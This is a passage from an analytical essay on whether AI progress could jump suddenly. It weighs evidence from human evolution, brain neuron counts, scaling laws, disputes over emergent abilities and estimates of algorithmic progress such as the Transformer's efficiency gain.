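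Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restate the argument more cautiously in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare the human case to a nuclear reaction, which dies away if each neutron leads to slightly less than one more and runs out of control if it leads to slightly more than one, though the underlying physics barely differs. Human brains are three or four times larger than those of chimpanzees and wired somewhat differently, and these differences were apparently enough to cross a threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which change mattered. It may have been communication, abstract thought, something nobody has considered, or several abilities that all had to be good enough together. They argue that nobody can therefore look at a current AI system and tell how close it is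 to a similar threshold.

However, without knowing which threshold humans crossed, nobody can tell whether AI has one ahead of it. AI might have already passed the equivalent point and improved only gradually, or it might never reach it. They grant that AI progress looks incremental by some measures, including the length of the tasks AI systems can complete. They also say their case for the danger of superintelligence does not depend on a threshold.

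### The average person and von Neumann

Differences among humans are harder for Christiano to explain. John von Neumann, who made major contributions to mathematics, physics and early computing, was far better at science and technology than the average person. Yet his brain was presumably about average in size, and he shared nearly all of his evolutionary history with everyone else. A difference between what evolution selected for in humans and in chimpanzees cannot explain this gap.

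When a reader raised this, Christiano said that his argument still applied but was somewhat weaker, because evolution has come closer to selecting humans for technical aptitude than it has chimpanzees. He also thought the answer depended on where human variation comes from. As a rough comparison, he looked at finishing times in a half-marathon, which had a standard deviation of more than 10%. If von Neumann was as exceptional as a runner four standard deviations above average, getting from an ordinary person to von Neumann might be like making a car 50% faster. The land speed record had taken about eight years to rise by that much each time, which was quicker than Christiano expected. If information technology improves ten times as fast as industry, the same gain would take less than a year. He admitted that the comparison seemed to undermine his point, and did not take it very seriously.

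Running speed is a poor guide to scientific talent, but the exchange still weakens the case that AI will pass slowly through the human range. A fast passage need not be a jump, because AI could cover the distance in several steps within a year. Von Neumann's achievements depended on culture too, since he could not have helped to design a computer if he had been born 50,000 years earlier with the same brain.

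### Clever individuals or clever groups

Experiments can partly answer how much of the human advantage lies in individuals. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half, who could talk but had not been to school. The physical tests involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tests involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what somebody else was looking at or trying to do. The table gives the share of correct answers.

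| Tests | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Physical, overall** | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Space | 71% | 71% | 60% |
| Quantities | 67% | 68% | 63% |
| Causality | 65% | 66% | 55% |
| **Social, overall** | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Learning from a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Communication | 72% | 57% | 55% |
| Understanding others' minds | 65% | 40% | 36% |

The children were ahead only in the social half of the table, whereas greater general intelligence alone should have put them ahead in both halves. In one of the causality tests, using a stick to reach a reward, chimpanzees beat the children by 74% to 23%. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these skills to acquire most of the other abilities that set humans apart.

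This is good evidence for AI Impacts' second reply, but it has limits. The social scores average three groups of tests equally, so about two thirds of the gap between children and chimpanzees comes from learning from a demonstration, which each participant attempted only three times. The chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who matches a chimpanzee of that age still has most of its mental growth ahead. The tests cannot show how much of that growth comes from culture and how much from a more capable brain. Herrmann and colleagues also mention the possibility that the special human skill could be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts, since the children did better on the causality tests that did not involve handling a tool.

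The tests may also be too crude to detect differences in general intelligence. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave them to 18 macaques and baboons, whose results were largely comparable to those of the apes. Ravens have done about as well as great apes on similar tests, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. If the tests hardly distinguish chimpanzees from macaques or ravens, a tie between chimpanzees and toddlers is weaker evidence that the two have similar general intelligence.

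Joseph Henrich of Harvard University is a leading advocate of the view that accumulated culture explains human success. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018), which he co-wrote, models how culture and brains could evolve together. In the simulation, larger brains are harder to sustain but can hold more useful knowledge, which individuals either work out for themselves or learn from others. Under a narrow set of conditions, including accurate copying, knowledge starts to build up over the generations. This favours brains that are better at learning from others, which lets still more knowledge build up. The process eventually produces tools and techniques that nobody could reinvent alone in a lifetime.

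Laboratory studies also support this view. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution* reviews experiments in which chains of volunteers passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand axes. According to the review, improvements are more likely to accumulate when people can teach or talk, and in larger or partly connected groups. People can improve a design without understanding why it works, as long as they copy the successful versions.

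Individual intelligence may still have been important, since brains and culture drive each other in the simulation and neither would develop far alone. But this evidence makes the human leap look less like the result of one small improvement to the mind and more like a feedback process that took a very long time to get going.

### Language models start with the culture

Developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so these systems begin with knowledge that took people thousands of years to collect. Developers have also always rewarded them for using that knowledge. This removes one likely cause of the human leap. Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to learn from, and so little reason to become much better at learning from others. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that language and science may not be thresholds for AI as they were for humans, because AI systems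 had some knowledge of both "from the get-go".

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, takes this further. Nearly everything an animal learns in its lifetime is lost when it dies. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, which comes to about 1.2 billion updates in a 20-year generation, compared with one step of genetic evolution. Even if culture saves only a ten-thousandth of what each generation learns, it advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes do. In his account, humans took off because culture let them keep some of this learning. AI developers don't lose learning on that scale, so no new system could make a comparable gain by starting to keep it. He concludes that the human case is no evidence at all for a leap in AI.

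Kulveit thinks Pope is too sure of the cause. Animals passed on what they learned long before humans did, including through imitation and parental teaching. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in certain brain areas respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another perform the same action. If so much machinery for imitation already existed, it is unclear why the benefit came only with humans. Perhaps something else changed, such as the arrival of symbolic language or of ideas that spread well enough to evolve on their own. Such a change could be abrupt even if the capacity to copy had grown smoothly. Kulveit also saw a good deal of waste in how AI learned in 2023. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4 did not retain what a user had explained to it once the user opened a new conversation.

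Kulveit is right that uncertainty about what caused the human jump does not rule out a similar jump in AI. Still, language models weaken the analogy more than they strengthen it. The best argument that they strengthen it is that an AI system that suddenly became better at using human knowledge would have all of it available at once, while humans had to wait a long time for it to accumulate. But the previous system had the same knowledge available. Two successive models differ in how well they use shared knowledge, as two people in the same society do, whereas a human and a chimpanzee also differ in whether they have that knowledge at all.

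The remaining possibility is that current systems lack some ability that would make their other abilities much more useful. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest long-term memory and continual learning as candidates. An AI population that kept and built on what its members learned would resemble early human culture more closely than a single better model does. Pope agrees that AI systems could take off quickly by contributing to AI research or by gathering their own training data. But he expects a smaller leap than the human one, because neither would suddenly start a process many orders of magnitude faster than anything before it.

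## Brain size and the effect of scale

Chimpanzee brains have the same main parts as human brains, and the most obvious difference between them is size. If size is the main reason humans achieve so much more, then a brain only a few times larger can be vastly more capable. AI Impacts calls this the "brain scaling" argument. In AI, the counterpart of a larger brain is more hardware, so running a bigger version of the same design might produce a sudden jump in capability.

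A second version of the argument compares people. People with larger brains score somewhat higher on intelligence tests, and modest differences in intelligence seem to produce large differences in some rare skills, such as devising new theories in physics. Computing hardware can vary far more than human brains, so it might produce much larger differences in these skills.

AI Impacts replies that if extra hardware brought outsized gains, developers would be using enormous amounts of it by the time they reached any given level of ability. It would be surprising if they left such a cheap improvement until the end. A jump would therefore happen only if the opportunity appeared suddenly, for instance because somebody discovered an algorithm that made much better use of hardware.

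This reply assumes that developers know how much additional hardware helps, but for a while they seem to have underestimated it. OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. GPT-3 followed a year later with 175 billion, 117 times as many. But developers did this catching up far below human level. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares cite an unofficial estimate of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4, about a thousand times as many as GPT-2 had four years earlier. Developers who scale up that eagerly are unlikely to be missing many easy gains, so the reply is stronger now than it was in 2018.

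The same figures bear on Yudkowsky and Soares's own suggestion that a model three or four times larger might be enough to cross a threshold like the one between chimpanzees and humans, though they add that it might take a new design and a decade of research. A thousandfold increase is five fourfold increases in a row. The models improved a great deal over those steps, but none of the steps opened a gap like the one between chimpanzees and humans.

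### Neurons in apes and humans

Neuroscientists used to think of the human brain as exceptional for a primate. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) reviewed counts that her laboratory made by breaking brain tissue into a uniform suspension of cell nuclei and counting a sample. The counts gave the human brain about 86 billion neurons, close to the 93 billion she would expect in any primate brain weighing 1.5 kilograms. She calls it a "linearly scaled-up primate brain". Her later chapter in *In the Light of Evolution* (2013) gives estimates for other apes and for extinct relatives of humans.

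| Species | Neurons in the brain (billions) |
|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 28 |
| Gorilla | 33 |
| *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus* | 27–35 |
| Early *Homo* species | 50–60 |
| *Homo erectus* | 62 |
| *Homo heidelbergensis* and Neanderthals | 76–90 |
| Modern humans | 86 |

Only the last figure is a direct count. Herculano-Houzel predicted the others, using brain or skull size for the extinct species. The count is also uncertain. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that it comes from four men's brains, which leaves the average for men between about 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five elderly women and got an average of 67 billion. Depending on which figures are right, humans have two to four times as many neurons as chimpanzees.

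So the premise that humans have a larger version of much the same brain is fairly well supported. The claim that more neurons led to vastly greater achievements is harder to defend. Neanderthals had about as many neurons as we do, and modern humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history. A threefold increase in neurons may have been necessary for modern technology, but it did not produce that technology quickly.

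The location of the neurons also matters. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total. But 251 billion of them were in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. The rest of the brain had about 6 billion, while the human cerebral cortex alone has 16 billion.

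Herculano-Houzel gives the brain-scaling argument some support. Gorillas have about three times as many neurons as baboons, and humans have about three times as many as gorillas, but she expects the second increase to matter much more. Because neurons work in combination, she thinks ability may grow exponentially with their number and may even have thresholds. The argument depends on this, but it is a conjecture. She admits that the differences in ability are hard to quantify, and comparisons between humans and gorillas also include the effects of culture.

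Her work on energy suggests one reason why evolution might have had a sudden opportunity that AI developers would not. Each billion neurons uses about 6 kilocalories a day, so a human brain needs about 516 kilocalories, a quarter of the body's energy. Apes eating raw food probably cannot spare enough for a brain that size, and she proposes that cooking removed this limit for our ancestors. If she is right, larger brains became possible fairly abruptly. The price of computing power, by contrast, has fallen at a steady rate for decades.

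### Brain size and test scores

The version of the argument based on differences between people depends on how closely brain size correlates with intelligence. *Of differing methods, disputed estimates and discordant interpretations* (Pietschnig, Gerdesmann and colleagues, 2022) combined 86 studies of more than 26,000 people and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ. Most reasonable ways of analysing the data gave correlations in the mid-0.20s. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* (Cox, Ritchie and colleagues, 2019) found a correlation of 0.276 in one large British sample.

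A correlation of 0.24 means that brain volume accounts for about 6% of the variation in IQ (0.24²). Most of the difference between an ordinary person and an outstanding physicist must therefore come from something other than brain volume.

The low correlation doesn't prove that tripling a brain would achieve little, because human brains vary so little in size that the correlation would be low even if size had a strong effect. In the British sample, one standard deviation of brain volume was just under 10% of the average, and a brain larger by that much was associated with a score about four IQ points higher. But size alone is an unreliable guide to intelligence even within this narrow range. Cox and colleagues note that men's brains are on average 1.41 standard deviations larger than women's. At four points per standard deviation, men would score about six points higher on average, yet studies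 find little or no difference in average intelligence.

Even so, the link is probably causal. According to Lee and Morris (2025), the sibling with the larger brain tends to have the higher IQ, which rules out some explanations that involve differences between families. In one genetic study, all 24 of the variants most clearly linked to larger brains were also linked to higher IQ, while only 151 of the 243 variants most clearly linked to higher IQ were also linked to larger brains. We would expect this pattern if brain size were one of many causes of intelligence. Lee and Morris add that the pattern weakens in larger genetic studies, and that brain volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number of neurons in certain regions.

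### How prediction error falls with computing power

AI developers can measure the effect of scale directly. They train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a huge amount of text. The model's average error is its "loss", which is low when the model gave a high probability to the token that actually came next. Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that loss falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data or computing power, with some of the trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes the relationship as

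L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computing power, L∞ is a floor that no amount of scale can get below, and A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the data.

The exponent α is small for language models, typically about 0.05. If we ignore the floor, tripling the computing power multiplies the loss by 3^(−0.05), a fall of about 5%. A tenfold increase cuts the loss by 11%, and halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computing power. The returns may also shrink as models grow. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that two exponents fit its data better than one, about 0.115 for small training runs and 0.032 for large ones. At those rates, a tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 23% for small runs but only 7% for large ones.

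According to scaling laws, each tripling of scale reduces a model's loss by a small, predictable amount. This would nearly rule out a jump if loss were the same as ability, but a small fall in average error can come with a large change in what a model can do. Scaling laws are also patterns in past data, so they can't guarantee that the next model will follow the curve.

### Why smooth improvement can look sudden

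Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, it completes the task with probability p²⁰. Raising p from 90% to 99% raises the success rate from about 12% to about 82%. The table shows what happens if each new model makes half as many mistakes per step as the last.

| Model | Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
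|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 0.004% |
| Second | 80% | 1% |
| Third | 90% | 12% |
| Fourth | 95% | 36% |
| Fifth | 97.5% | 60% |
| Sixth | 98.75% | 78% |

Someone who tested only the second and fifth models would think the ability had appeared suddenly. Testing all six would show it rising over several generations, and giving credit for each correct step would show steady progress from the start. Real models can sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, which makes the rise less steep than this calculation suggests.

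### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected cases in which language models seemed to gain abilities suddenly as they grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones lack it, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the idea across the sciences. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the number of cases at over 100. In one, models did little better than chance at arithmetic, even when given a few worked examples, until they reached about 13 billion parameters.

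Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps might be a mirage created by how researchers scored the tests. If the scorer demands an exact match, a sum with one wrong digit counts as wrong, the same effect as in the 20-step task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the curves became smooth when Schaeffer's team scored the same models on the probability of each token.

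This explains many apparent jumps, but some of them can still matter. A computer program in which 90% of the lines are correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work, so an all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters. A continuous score is still useful because it shows the ability improving before the jump, which makes the jump easier to predict. Also, not every jump disappears under continuous scores. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) says only that some do.

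More recent experiments suggest that both sides were partly right. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times from different random starting points. In one experiment they trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, even where the most common result jumped from failure to success.

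Suppose that 30% of training runs produce an ability at one model size and 70% do at the next. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 49% chance of seeing a failure followed by a success (0.7 × 0.7), and could easily conclude that the ability appears suddenly between the two sizes. Large models are so expensive that developers rarely train the same one twice.

The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so the scoring cannot fully explain them. They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters after they reset its last layers to random values and trained it further. Some copies learned to answer multiple-choice questions in the required format, while others scored close to zero. All copies of a model three times larger learned the format. The addition task also had one true threshold. No model below a minimum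 size could do the longer sums. Just above that size a few could do them well, though most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside a model, using models with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained ten times at each size and saved at intervals during training. In one test, a model had to repeat part of a sequence it had already seen. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this, but all ten at each of the two largest sizes did. The probability of the right answer stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved version and the next, usually 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000.

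The rise coincided with a change in the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the attention patterns of up to 16 heads from the version just after the rise into the version just before it, the earlier version gained most of the improvement. Its performance had apparently been limited because it hadn't learned which tokens to draw on.

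These abrupt changes are real, but they happen while a single model trains and involve very narrow skills. Scores on broader tests change much more smoothly. *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty training runs of the same family of models, reports that scores on standard tests were largely stable from run to run and improved predictably with size, except on tests so hard that every model was guessing. A test with many questions averages over skills that models learn at different times. If a model learns a hundred equally important skills abruptly but separately, its total score rises in steps of 1%. This fits AI Impacts' historical data, where narrow measures jumped more often than measures of overall usefulness.

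### What else a jump would need

Scale could still produce a jump in general ability if many skills depended on a single missing one, a possibility that the comparison with chimpanzees also left open. This happens in a simple form in small models, which can learn some skills only after they learn where to look. Nobody has shown that a single missing skill is behind most of what larger models cannot do. The experiments that track abrupt learning most closely can't rule this out, because they used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

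A developer could also jump ahead by using vastly more hardware than anyone had before. With an exponent of 0.05, a hundredfold increase would cut prediction error by only about a fifth, though a model might go from almost always failing at some long tasks to usually succeeding. Such a leap gets harder as budgets grow, because developers can afford to multiply a small research budget by a hundred, but not the largest one.

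Without one of these conditions, more hardware should bring steady gains in general ability, with sharp rises on particular tasks. A new algorithm could change this by making developers' existing hardware much more effective.

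## A single key algorithm

A new algorithm can make the same hardware far more useful, and some people think that a single one is most of what general intelligence requires. AI Impacts calls this the "one algorithm" argument. It has three premises:

1. General intelligence depends on one simple idea, or very few.
2. People find simple ideas in a small number of steps, perhaps only one.
3. If an idea is very valuable, each step towards it brings a great deal of progress.

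If intelligence depends on a single key algorithm, AI would jump when somebody found it. AI Impacts gives several reasons why people suspect that intelligence is simple. Evolution arrived at it fairly quickly. The thinking needed to play Go might be almost enough for a large class of intellectual work, if a system could also find its way around many different contexts. And deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may already be the key algorithm and need only more hardware and some adjustment.

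If we already have the key algorithm, progress should mostly follow the growth of computing power, which has been steady. A jump is more likely if nobody has found the algorithm yet, because there may be far more hardware than it needs by the time somebody does. People who expect a jump call this a hardware overhang.

AI Impacts replies that people have invented many simple things and jumps have still been rare. The claim that intelligence is simpler than any of those inventions needs a strong reason, and AI Impacts knew of none. It would find the argument compelling if such a reason emerged and if very simple innovations turned out to cause jumps it had overlooked. Its later count of 38 trends gives only a hint about whether simple innovations cause jumps. Some of the jumps it found, such as nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor, depended on discoveries about nature, while others,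 such as the *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge, came mostly from building something much bigger.

### Secret sauce and universality

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, calls the missing idea "secret sauce". He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to figure out, so somebody usually makes that first. He thinks that breakthroughs that depend on one key insight are historically uncommon, and that the closest comparisons for AGI are earlier uses of AI, which owed relatively little to key insights.

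Christiano asked people who disagreed with him for their best historical examples. One reader suggested looking for new algorithms that solved typical problems a hundred times faster than the old ones. Christiano knew of none with much economic impact, but said he would probably change his view a lot if they were common.

Yudkowsky answered with the cases he also uses against smooth progress in general, such as fission weapons and AlphaGo, and added the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Not all of these cases involve a single idea. He says AlphaFold 2 combined many pieces that already had precedents, and that only DeepMind knew how to put them together. This supports his claim that AI can jump, but not the claim that intelligence is simple. The Transformer is a better test because researchers have since measured how much it helped.

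Christiano also discusses a threshold of universality, above which an AI could learn anything, given enough time. On this view, a weak AI is like a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks, and the AI suddenly becomes far more capable when the handicap disappears. Christiano objects that if universality is so useful, developers will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it as early as possible, so the first universal AI would be fairly weak. In 2018 he thought people could already build one, but that it would be too slow to be worth the trouble.

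Yudkowsky agrees that the first universal AI may well be weak in some ways. But its developers could then give it a hundred times as much computing power. It might also have skills that early humans lacked, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic and inspecting its own program. Christiano doesn't show in his reply that the AI would need years to become powerful.

The reply also assumes that developers can achieve universality if they accept some tradeoff. If they don't know how to build it, giving up speed won't let them get it early. Christiano recognizes this and says the question is then almost the same as whether there is a secret sauce.

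### Knowing how to learn

Gloor suggests that the key ingredient could be knowing how to learn. The internet contains a huge amount of good and bad information, and a system that can't tell them apart will learn little of value from it. A system slightly above some threshold might choose better material, learn from it how to choose better still, and keep improving.

Gloor illustrates this with a thought experiment in which his 12-year-old self is uploaded to a computer, copied many times, and given 1,000 years of subjective time, without ageing, to study the whole internet and produce something new and useful. He expects the copies to fail. He thinks copies of his 19-year-old self would probably fail too, but would have some chance of being extremely useful. Gloor doesn't find it obvious that the results would improve gradually between those ages. They might jump at the age when the copies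 can divide up the work sensibly and notice when their plans need to change.

He himself raises the objection that people rarely become much more capable by reading advice on how to learn. He suggests that most of the advice is already obvious to gifted people who grew up among others with good habits. An AI that had never had such an upbringing might gain much more from it.

The thought experiment makes a sharp difference in results plausible, but the ability behind those results could still improve smoothly. Suppose one group's useful knowledge grows by 0.1% a year and another's by 1%. After 1,000 years, the first group's knowledge has grown 2.7-fold and the second's about 21,000-fold. Anyone who saw only the final results would think the second group had something the first lacked entirely. Developers would be less surprised if they had tested a series of systems with growth rates in between.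 Developers also do some of the choosing themselves when they filter training text, so AI has already gained part of this benefit.

### A brain-like successor to language models

*Foom & Doom 1* (Steven Byrnes, 2025) is the most developed recent version of the one-algorithm argument. Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who also studies the brain, expects superintelligence (AI that works things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field) to come from a yet-undiscovered kind of AI closer to the human brain, rather than from language models. He expects this new AI to go from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence in two years at most, and he doesn't rule out a single training run covering the whole distance. Once it does anything impressive, he thinks it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to reach superintelligence. He says the scenario *AI 2027*, which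 Kokotajlo co-wrote, puts the same step at millions of person-years.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain. He describes it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm, with about 100 million repeating units of roughly six layers each. People have used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, though evolution prepared it for none of them. The instructions for building the brain fit into a fairly small genome. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so Byrnes concludes that at least one very powerful learning algorithm is still undiscovered.

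Byrnes expects the last stretch to be short because of how such an AI would learn. Language models become useful early by imitating human writing, but he thinks this limits them to what people already know. A brain-like AI would learn largely from scratch, as AlphaZero did with board games. Anything that could stop it from becoming superintelligent would also stop it from doing valuable intellectual work, so the hard part would be over before anyone took much notice. He also guesses that one gaming graphics card could train it to human level, in which case neither money nor hardware would slow it down much. His forecast doesn't depend on AI speeding up its own development.

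Even if the cortex is uniform, its algorithm need not be simple. One commenter on the post pointed out that the cortex's layers, with their different cell types and connections, could contain six or perhaps twenty separate innovations. Evolution proceeds by small steps, so each innovation was probably useful by itself. A brain-like AI with only some of them should be useful too, and the others could take a long time to find. But another commenter compared the brain to a modern steam engine. Engineers developed it from cruder engines that all worked, but someone copying it part by part may have nothing that runs until the last part is in place.

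Byrnes accepts that partial versions may exist. He claims only that they won't do anything impressive that language models can't already do. This makes his forecast hard to test in advance, since an obscure research programme would look much the same whether or not it was about to succeed.

Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, objected that simplicity doesn't make progress quick. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of a modern language model, but developers needed many years to work it out. He expects early versions of a new approach to be inefficient, so somebody would run them on a huge cluster more than a year before they could run on a gaming card. Developers could also combine them with language models or train them on human writing, which would make the transition smoother. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. He argues that a person who hears something confusing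 asks what it means, and that a habit of repeating it instead would get in the way of understanding.

Other critics doubt that the cortex contains a missing idea. One commenter cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge's view that machine learning researchers have already worked out many of the cortex's secrets. The commenter also noted that several newer designs match the Transformer but don't beat it by much, as if something other than the algorithm were limiting them all. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, questions whether the brain must have a much better way of learning because people learn to drive in about thirty hours, far less than self-driving cars need. The essay argues that new drivers have already had about two decades of training in how the world works. Byrnes agrees that the comparison is unfair, but says his case rests on the fact that nobody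 has yet built AGI.

Another difficulty for the claim that the cortex is the key is that chimpanzees have one too, so its algorithm can't be enough by itself to produce human-level intelligence. Byrnes could reply that a developer would only have to make the system bigger, which is much faster than waiting for evolution to enlarge a brain. That reply is reasonable if the algorithm needs as little computing power as he thinks.

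One might also expect somebody to have found such a powerful algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies rarely see a sudden breakthrough that could have come many years earlier, but he gives wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin as examples of such breakthroughs. He also predicts that language models will help researchers find the algorithm only in the way a search engine or a programming library does. If language models are good enough to discover the new kind of AI themselves, it will probably arrive in a world they have already changed. Byrnes says he isn't sure this would matter to his case, which is about what happens after the discovery.

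### When an idea arrives late

The size of a jump from a new idea also depends on how the idea combines with computing power. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo calls the two substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each makes the other more valuable. Suppose an AI's performance equals its computing power, which starts at 1 and doubles every year. Its performance reaches 16 after four years and 256 after eight.

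A substitute might be a set of hand-written rules that adds 16 units to performance. If somebody writes them in year four, performance rises from 16 to 32, which equals one year of growth. In year eight, it rises from 256 to 272, or about a month of growth. A complement might raise performance to the power of 1.5. In year four, that takes performance from 16 to 64, which equals two years of growth. In year eight, it takes performance from 256 to 4,096, or four years of growth.

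Ngo guessed that AI was moving from substitutes to complements because researchers had relied heavily on human knowledge of particular subjects but had begun to look for better ways to use computing power.

### How much individual ideas have contributed

The history of language models gives some support to this guess. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, meaning that a developer could reach the same performance with 1/22,000 of the computing power.

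Researchers trained small models and removed newer components one at a time. Most components gave a gain of less than 2x. Combining the changes they tested gave a gain of 7.9x, much less than the 21.7x they got by multiplying the separate gains.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older type of network that Transformers replaced. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9 times the LSTM's efficiency at a low level of performance to 29 times at a higher one. Extrapolating the trend gives about 77 times at the computing levels of 2017 and 352 times at those of 2023. The table shows how they account for the total gain at 2023 levels, with shares on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply.

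| Change | Efficiency gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

This makes the Transformer a complement to computing power, and algorithmic progress looks very uneven. But the estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, whose largest model had 29 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as GPT-2. LSTMs might also do better after years of tuning at large scale. The total excludes improvements in training data and everything after 2023.

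Whether the Transformer was a jump depends on the trend it is compared with. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that it brought about a sevenfold gain, or nearly two years of algorithmic progress. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a 60-fold figure to the same team, which would be nearly four years by the same calculation. The computing power behind notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a 77-fold gain is worth about three years of that growth. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at how fast the computing power needed to match another developer's earlier results falls. At the rate in its title, a 77-fold gain would take about a year.

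The answer would be very different if all earlier progress in algorithms had been as slow as the minor innovations in the table, which improved efficiency only 2.6-fold in eleven years. A 77-fold gain would then equal about fifty years of progress. The true trend was probably faster, since the table leaves out better data and some other innovations. But it is quite possible that the Transformer was a large jump in algorithms and only a small one in what AI could do, because growing computing power was already improving AI so quickly.

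By the same figures, if developers had kept using LSTMs until 2023 and then found the Transformer, they would have gained a factor of about 352 at once. That equals roughly four years of growth in computing power, compared with three in 2017, so a six-year delay would have made the jump about a year bigger. An idea that depended more strongly on scale could have a larger effect, but a late Transformer, the most important idea so far, would have fallen well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for even a moderate jump.

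Reasoning models are a more recent test. Developers train them to work through a problem at length before answering, and OpenAI released the first, o1, in 2024. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more computing power the ordinary model GPT-4o would have needed in its initial training to match reasoning models. On three mathematics and science tests, it would have needed around ten times as much, though individual estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times. A tenfold gain equals about a year and a half of growth in computing power. It came from less than 20% more training, but reasoning models also use much more computing power each time they answer. They showed essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the tests Epoch AI examined.

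The effect on overall progress looks more like a faster rate of improvement than a single jump. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best models improved by about 8 points a year on its capabilities index before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The acceleration began some months before o1 came out, so reasoning may be only part of the cause.

Byrnes draws a different lesson from this history. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he estimates that, apart from the Transformer, improvements to the core learning algorithm have made training perhaps ten times as efficient since 2018. He takes this as evidence, though not very strong evidence, that researchers quickly get close to the best version of an approach, so a new kind of AI wouldn't need a long series of refinements.

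His own example also shows how much the other improvements can add up to. Training a model as good as GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later, a roughly 600-fold drop. Byrnes suggests this might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient use of the hardware and 8 from better data. Developers needed years to make these gains, even though they had the Transformer from the start.

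Gundlach and colleagues point out another obstacle to a sudden discovery by a small group. An idea whose benefits grow with scale may look modest in a small experiment, so researchers may not recognize its value until they test it with a lot of computing power. Byrnes expects the brain-like algorithm to be an exception, because it would need little computing power and could learn without a huge collection of human writing. If he is right, the history of language models is a poor guide to how suddenly the algorithm would arrive.

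## Whether the first human-level AI would start far above earlier systems

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to do nothing impressive until shortly before it becomes superintelligent. AI Impacts considers a more general version of this idea, which it calls "starting high". In this version, the first system of a new kind may, for whatever reason, score far above all earlier systems on some important measure.

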